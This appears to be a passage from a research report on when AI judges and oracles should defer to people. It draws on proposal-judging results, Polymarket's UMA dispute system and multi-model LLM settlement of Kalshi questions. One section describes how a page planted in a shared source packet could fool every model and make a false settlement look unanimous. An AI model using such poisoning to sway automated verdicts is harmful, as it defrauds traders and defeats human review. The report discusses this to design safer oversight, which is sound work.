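If the reviewer errs on 23% of pairs and each deferral adds 0.05 to the loss, deferring every pair would have an expected loss of 0.28, compared with 0.40 for letting Fable 5 decide. The judge should therefore decide only when it is at least 72% sure. It is unclear whether Fable 5's confidence would have triggered deferral. A calibrated judge with 60% accuracy would average 60% confidence and defer most pairs, while an overconfident one with the same accuracy could decide nearly all of them itself.

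Swapping the order of the proposals, as SCOPE does, wouldn't have given much warning of Fable 5's errors. Fable 5 was wrong 40% of the time, but the swap changed its stated probabilities by only about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 25 for some other models.

An operator could instead use a labelled sample to decide which types of case to defer. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different research questions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of these when it could see the questions, and the experts were right on an estimated 76%, so a fee of 0.05 would use up most of the benefit of deferring. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 31% of those and the experts on 82%. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised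 Fable 5's score on these pairs to 47%. Eighteen pairs are too few for precise figures, but a gap this large would justify sending such pairs to a person however sure the judge is.

The benchmark leaves out most of the comparisons that experts find difficult. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers' preferences matched each other 53% of the time. After discussion, preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time, but those held with weak or moderate confidence matched less than half the time. Agreement also doesn't prove that the preferred proposal would lead to better research.

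For an ordinary pair of proposals, there may be no reviewer who reliably does better than the judge. But the experts' confidence was informative, so a system that defers such cases should let the reviewer abstain too. Finding out whether an expert has a firm view takes time. The researchers each spent about half an hour on every set of three proposals, including discussion.

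## Systems in use: disputes settled by machines and people

A prediction market sells contracts on questions such as who will win an election. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Somebody has to rule on whether the event happened, and some traders gain if the ruling is wrong. On Kalshi, a regulated American market, staff check the outcome against a source named in advance and a committee decides ambiguous cases, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Polymarket, a larger market that runs on a blockchain, instead accepts an answer from anyone who will stake money on it.

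### A claim stands unless someone pays to object

Polymarket gets its answers from UMA's "optimistic oracle". An oracle in this sense is a service that reports facts about the world to a program that pays out money. This one is optimistic because it treats an answer as correct until someone objects. UMA describes the process as follows:

1. Someone posts a question with rules for answering it, a reward for the answer and the size of the bond, a refundable deposit.
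2. Anyone may propose an answer by posting the bond.
3. A challenge period begins. If nobody objects before it ends, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with the reward.
4. Anyone who objects must post a bond too. If the objection succeeds, the challenger receives part of the proposer's bond.
5. People who have staked UMA's own token settle the dispute by vote. They submit secret votes over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24, and an answer needs at least 65% of the staked tokens to win.

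Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* lists a $750 bond and a $2 reward for proposing an answer. A proposer with no other interest in the market breaks even when 2p = 750(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer will stand, so they should propose an answer only if they are at least 99.7% sure of it. The same kind of penalty makes it worthwhile for a model to abstain below a stated confidence, but here an error loses 375 times as much as a correct answer earns.

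But many proposers also stand to gain from how the market settles. A trader who would gain $100,000 from a false settlement can afford to risk $750, and a false proposal is profitable on average if the chance that nobody will challenge it is more than about 0.7%. The traders on the other side protect the market, because they would lose as much from a false settlement and so have good reason to watch for one.

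UMA's system gathers evidence only when someone pays to object. On most questions, such as who won a football match, everyone can see the answer, so a vote would change nothing and, by the value-of-information rule, would be worth less than it costs. UMA describes the bond as a bounty for anyone with evidence against the claim. A challenge thus signals that someone is confident enough to risk money that further evidence will change the outcome.

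Voting only on challenged proposals can greatly reduce expected loss. Suppose 1% of proposals are false, a vote always gets the right answer, and each vote counts as 0.05 of an error. Voting on every proposal would have an expected loss of 0.05 per question. If the system waits for challenges and a fifth of the false proposals slip through, the expected loss is 0.0024, with 0.002 from those errors and 0.0004 from votes on the other false proposals. Under these assumptions, waiting is better unless more than about 21% of proposals are false. Bonds also make it expensive to flood the system, because 400 false proposals would put $300,000 at risk.

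If an advocate convinces a judge of a false claim, the judge's confidence can pass the threshold, but a sceptic can still object. The optimistic system depends on that sceptic noticing in time and being able to afford the bond. A buyer disputing a $40 parcel is unlikely to post a $750 bond, so an operator who copied this design would need to scale the bond to the claim or pay independent checkers.

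### How often people object

UMA says that 99.8% of requests currently settle without a vote. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) reports challenges in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, under 1% of those settled through UMA. The counts cover different periods, and a challenge doesn't always lead to a vote, because Polymarket may accept a second proposal that nobody challenges.

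The disputed markets are much larger than average. Only about one market in 320 was disputed, but Mahrous and Di Pietro found that these markets carried 5.8% of all trading volume, or roughly $3.9 billion. An operator who looked only at the share of markets disputed would greatly underestimate how much money depends on the votes.

They also looked for warning signs in the wording of the contracts. The odds of a dispute were about five times as high when they could identify no source for the answer as when the contract named an automatic data feed. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds. These are only associations, but they suggest that clearer questions could prevent some disputes. The model ranked markets by risk fairly well (an AUROC of 0.78) but could not reliably predict individual disputes, which are so rare that nearly all the markets it flagged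 would be false alarms.

Language models also did poorly at predicting from a market's rules whether it would be disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had been disputed. The best model classified 57% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%. So it seems unwise to decide from the wording alone which cases deserve a closer look. The optimistic oracle avoids this problem by leaving the choice to people who follow the events.

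Polymarket can also settle a market without a winner, which is close to abstaining. This happened in 3,491 of the 802,863 markets (0.4%) in Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, through an even split, a void or some other settlement.

### A dispute over the meaning of a deadline

In one market, traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. It sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but didn't disclose the sale until June 1, in a filing with the US securities regulator. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that someone had proposed "No" before people noticed the filing. A trader challenged that answer, and a second "No" followed.

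Traders challenged the second "No" as well, which sent the market to its final review. Polymarket held that confirmation outside the time frame didn't count, The Block reported in *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The market settled as "No". On July 3, two traders who had bet on "Yes" sued Polymarket in a New York court. They say in their complaint that the company's filing was the market's named source for settling the question, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*.

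After June 1, the dispute shifted from whether the sale had happened to whether a sale before the deadline counted if the proof came after it. More evidence about the sale couldn't settle that, so it would have been useful to ask whoever wrote the rules to clarify them, ideally before anyone placed a bet.

Other large disputes have been about the meaning of a word. In a 2025 market with more than $200 million in trading, voters had to decide whether a dark jacket worn by President Zelenskyy of Ukraine was a "suit". A dispute in June 2026 was over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a contract's requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine token holders controlled half the voting power and would have needed only another 15% to decide a vote by themselves.

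UMA's voters have an incentive to predict the majority, because those who vote against it lose some of their stake to those who vote with it. This rewards accuracy if each voter expects the others to follow the evidence. But a voter who knows the right answer does better by joining the majority if they expect it to be wrong. UMA also penalises people who don't vote, so an unsure voter can't safely abstain.

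UMA's main safeguard against a corrupt majority is the value of its token. Withdrawing a stake takes a week, and a vote that plainly contradicted reality should make the token's price fall in that time. This deters a false ruling on a clear question much better than a self-interested ruling on an ambiguous one, where nobody can prove that the voters were wrong.

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the vote. Five models searched the web for information about 259 disputed markets and were told to use only what was available before the decision. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final settlement in 89.6% of the markets, and GPT-4o matched it in 78.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA, so if the voters got the Strategy market wrong, a model that made the same mistake would be counted as correct.

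Each model answered every question three times. Qwen Max disagreed with UMA on 28 of the 259 markets but varied its answer on only 10 of the 259, so in at least 18 of the disagreements it gave the same answer all three times. Asking the model again would not have revealed those disagreements.

### Three models on 1,189 settled questions

Kota tested when an AI system could settle such questions without people. The test used 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed in or after May 2025, so the models were less likely to have learned the answers in training. For each question, three models read the same packet of up to ten web sources, answered "yes" or "no", and stated their confidence. The models were GPT-5 nano (called GPT-4o in Kota's tables), DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B.

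| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Single models | 81.2–82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.1% |

The weighted vote got about 12 more questions right than the best single model. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the reported tests compare the voting methods only with one another. The weighted vote's lead over the simple majority could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

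In the discussion condition, the models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasoning. They abandoned 45 right answers and corrected 43 wrong ones, a net loss of two. Kota attributes the condition's much lower accuracy to confidently wrong models persuading ones that were right, but the net loss seems too small to explain it. The lower accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against letting panels argue over fixed evidence than it appears.

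Nearly all of the gap existed before the discussion began. Reversing those changes shows that each model's first, independent answers were right on only about 75–76% of the questions. The two conditions used different prompts for those answers. The prompt in the discussion condition told models to rely only on the evidence provided, which may have led them to answer "no" whenever the sources were incomplete, though Kota didn't test this. The experiment therefore shows that this discussion didn't help, but not that it caused the seven-point drop.

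Persuasion may have made the OpenAI model less accurate. It changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and 16 wrong answers to right ones, while DeepSeek corrected nine answers and got three wrong that it had first got right.

### Deciding only when all three agree

Kota then asked which questions the system should have decided. The table divides the independent answers by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91.

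| Models' answers | Questions | Accuracy of majority vote | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.5% | 20 |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.2% | 69 |

If the system decided only the first group, it would cover 47% of questions with a selective risk of 2.1% and defer the other 626 to people. Agreement and confidence are both useful here, because relying on unanimity alone would leave 114 errors among 978 verdicts, and high confidence gave the operator almost no information when the models disagreed.

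The best cut-off depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. The unanimous answers with lower confidence were wrong about 25% of the time, so the system should leave them undecided if an abstention is less than a quarter as bad as an error. If an abstention counts as 0.20 of an error, deciding only the unanimous answers with higher confidence gives an average loss of 0.115, compared with 0.131 for deciding every unanimous case and 0.171 for deciding everything. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show what the loss would be if people decided the remaining questions.

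An operator should also expect an error rate somewhat above 2.1%. The exact binomial upper bound for 12 errors in 563 verdicts is about 3.4%, assuming that the questions are independent and the threshold was fixed in advance. Kota took the threshold from the same data, though using a median is less likely to understate the error rate than picking a threshold for its accuracy. The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because the 1,189 questions came from only 703 markets and errors on related questions can occur together.

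The policy would be expensive at Polymarket's scale, because deferring 53% of 800,000 markets would require more than 420,000 human reviews. Under the optimistic oracle, well under 1% of markets go to a vote. Some of the reviews could be unnecessary, since the models were right on 313 of the 415 unanimous cases with lower confidence. An operator could combine the two approaches by letting the models propose answers and allowing time for objections, but the study didn't test such a system.

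### Errors that every model shares

Requiring unanimity catches an error only if at least one model avoids it. The three models were all wrong on 114 of the 1,189 questions, compared with about seven expected if their errors had been independent. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

One reason is that the models read the same sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it. All three models saw lists of other hosts and answered "no". Another model reading the same sources would probably have given the same answer.

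In other cases, the models' answers were similarly overcautious even though the evidence was adequate. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models wrongly answered "no" because none of the sources confirmed that a bill had become law.

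If each model ran its own search, missing sources would be less likely to mislead all of them at once. Kota used a shared packet of sources to compare the models' reasoning fairly, but a working system doesn't need one. A shared packet is also an easy target for someone who profits from a false settlement, because one planted page reaches every model. Kota suggests that a planted page that fooled only two of the three models would split the vote and trigger human review. A page that fooled all three would produce a unanimous vote, making the false answer look like one of the safest in the set.

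### A third answer for missing evidence

Kota's models had to answer "yes" or "no", with instructions to use their best judgement if the evidence was ambiguous. One question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. All ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models' output stated that forecasts couldn't show what had happened, but they still answered "no", which was wrong because the index had passed that level.

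Kota therefore proposes abstention as a third output. If two models abstain and one answers "yes", the system would defer the question to a person instead of treating the single vote as a verdict. Some errors that are now unanimous would become mixed results, which the present filter could catch. UMA's experimental bot already has a similar output, "Too Early", for when the evidence is insufficient.

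How much this would help depends on whether the models used the option, and controlled tests suggest they would use it too little. An operator could add a check that doesn't rely on the models' judgement. In the stock index case, a program could have compared dates and found that every source predated the period in question. It could then have blocked the verdict and searched again, or taken the figure from a financial database.

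These results come from a retrospective test. The events were over, and the search could return pages published up to a day after the market's resolution date. Nobody stood to gain by fooling the models, whereas in live use people would have money at stake and would learn what kind of page the system trusts. The test also treated Kalshi's settlements as the correct answers, so if Kalshi's staff settled a market incorrectly, a model that got the question right would be marked wrong.

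### Unanimity in a mathematics benchmark

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar deferral rule to compare language models on mathematics that may be too hard for people to mark. Eight models wrote questions for one another. The model that wrote a question could accept each answer or point to a specific flaw, and the two models could then debate the objection for up to five turns each. The other six models acted as judges. Their verdict stood if it was unanimous, and otherwise the case went to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. The researchers dropped any case that these people couldn't resolve.

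This rule sent far fewer cases to people than Kota's would have. Of about 620 disputed answers, the judges unanimously upheld the objection in 566 and unanimously rejected it in 10. The other 44 went to people. Judging by the win totals, people upheld about 27 of those objections and rejected about 15. No dispute seems to have been dropped as unresolved, since all 1,897 question-and-answer pairs in the final ranking have a winner.

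The researchers had already removed many defective questions by admitting a question to the contest only if its author's answer survived objections from every other model. Of 2,464 possible pairs, 567 (23%) failed this test, even though authors had up to five attempts at each question. A prediction market can't discard a badly worded question as easily as a benchmark can, because people have already bet on it.

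It also helps that the judges ruled on one alleged flaw at a time, as in the debate protocols that narrow a dispute to a single step. But the judges upheld 98% of the objections on which they were unanimous, so a panel that upheld every objection would have produced nearly the same counts. Separate evidence suggests that most objections were sound. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used in place of an answer key, agreed with 88–96% of them, depending on which model raised them, but it may share some of the judges' mistakes.

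Human review of 186 claims took about 90 hours, including preliminary experiments, or roughly half an hour per claim. At that rate, reviewing all 620 disputed answers would have taken about 300 hours.

### Errors that nobody challenged

Public records of these systems include how many cases they settle, how often someone objects and how the objections end, but contain little about false claims that nobody challenged. A dispute rate of 0.3% could arise if 0.4% of proposals are false and challengers catch three-quarters of them, in which case 0.1% of proposals become false settlements. The same rate could arise if 3% are false and challengers catch only a tenth, in which case 2.7% become false settlements. UMA's low dispute rate is therefore consistent with either a low or a much higher rate of false settlements.

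Overturned proposals are ambiguous evidence too. A vote against a proposal may correct an error or introduce one, and the Strategy lawsuit shows that people can still disagree after the final ruling. The records are also incomplete. Mahrous and Di Pietro found a log of challenges for only 66% of their markets.

Contradictions between accepted claims can expose some hidden errors. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question, where neither answer had an objection upheld against it. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of the 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, meaning that at least one answer in each was wrong. The share was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. This method can't find an error that both models make. Prediction markets could run the same check on related contracts, for example by looking for contracts settled as if two candidates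 had both won the same election.

A random audit would be more informative. An independent team could draw settled cases that nobody had challenged and research each one without seeing the original answer. If it checked 965 and found no errors, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.31% of unchallenged settlements were wrong, which is about the share of Polymarket settlements that people dispute. The team should also draw a separate sample from the largest markets, because a simple random sample would consist mostly of small ones, where a false settlement does the least damage.
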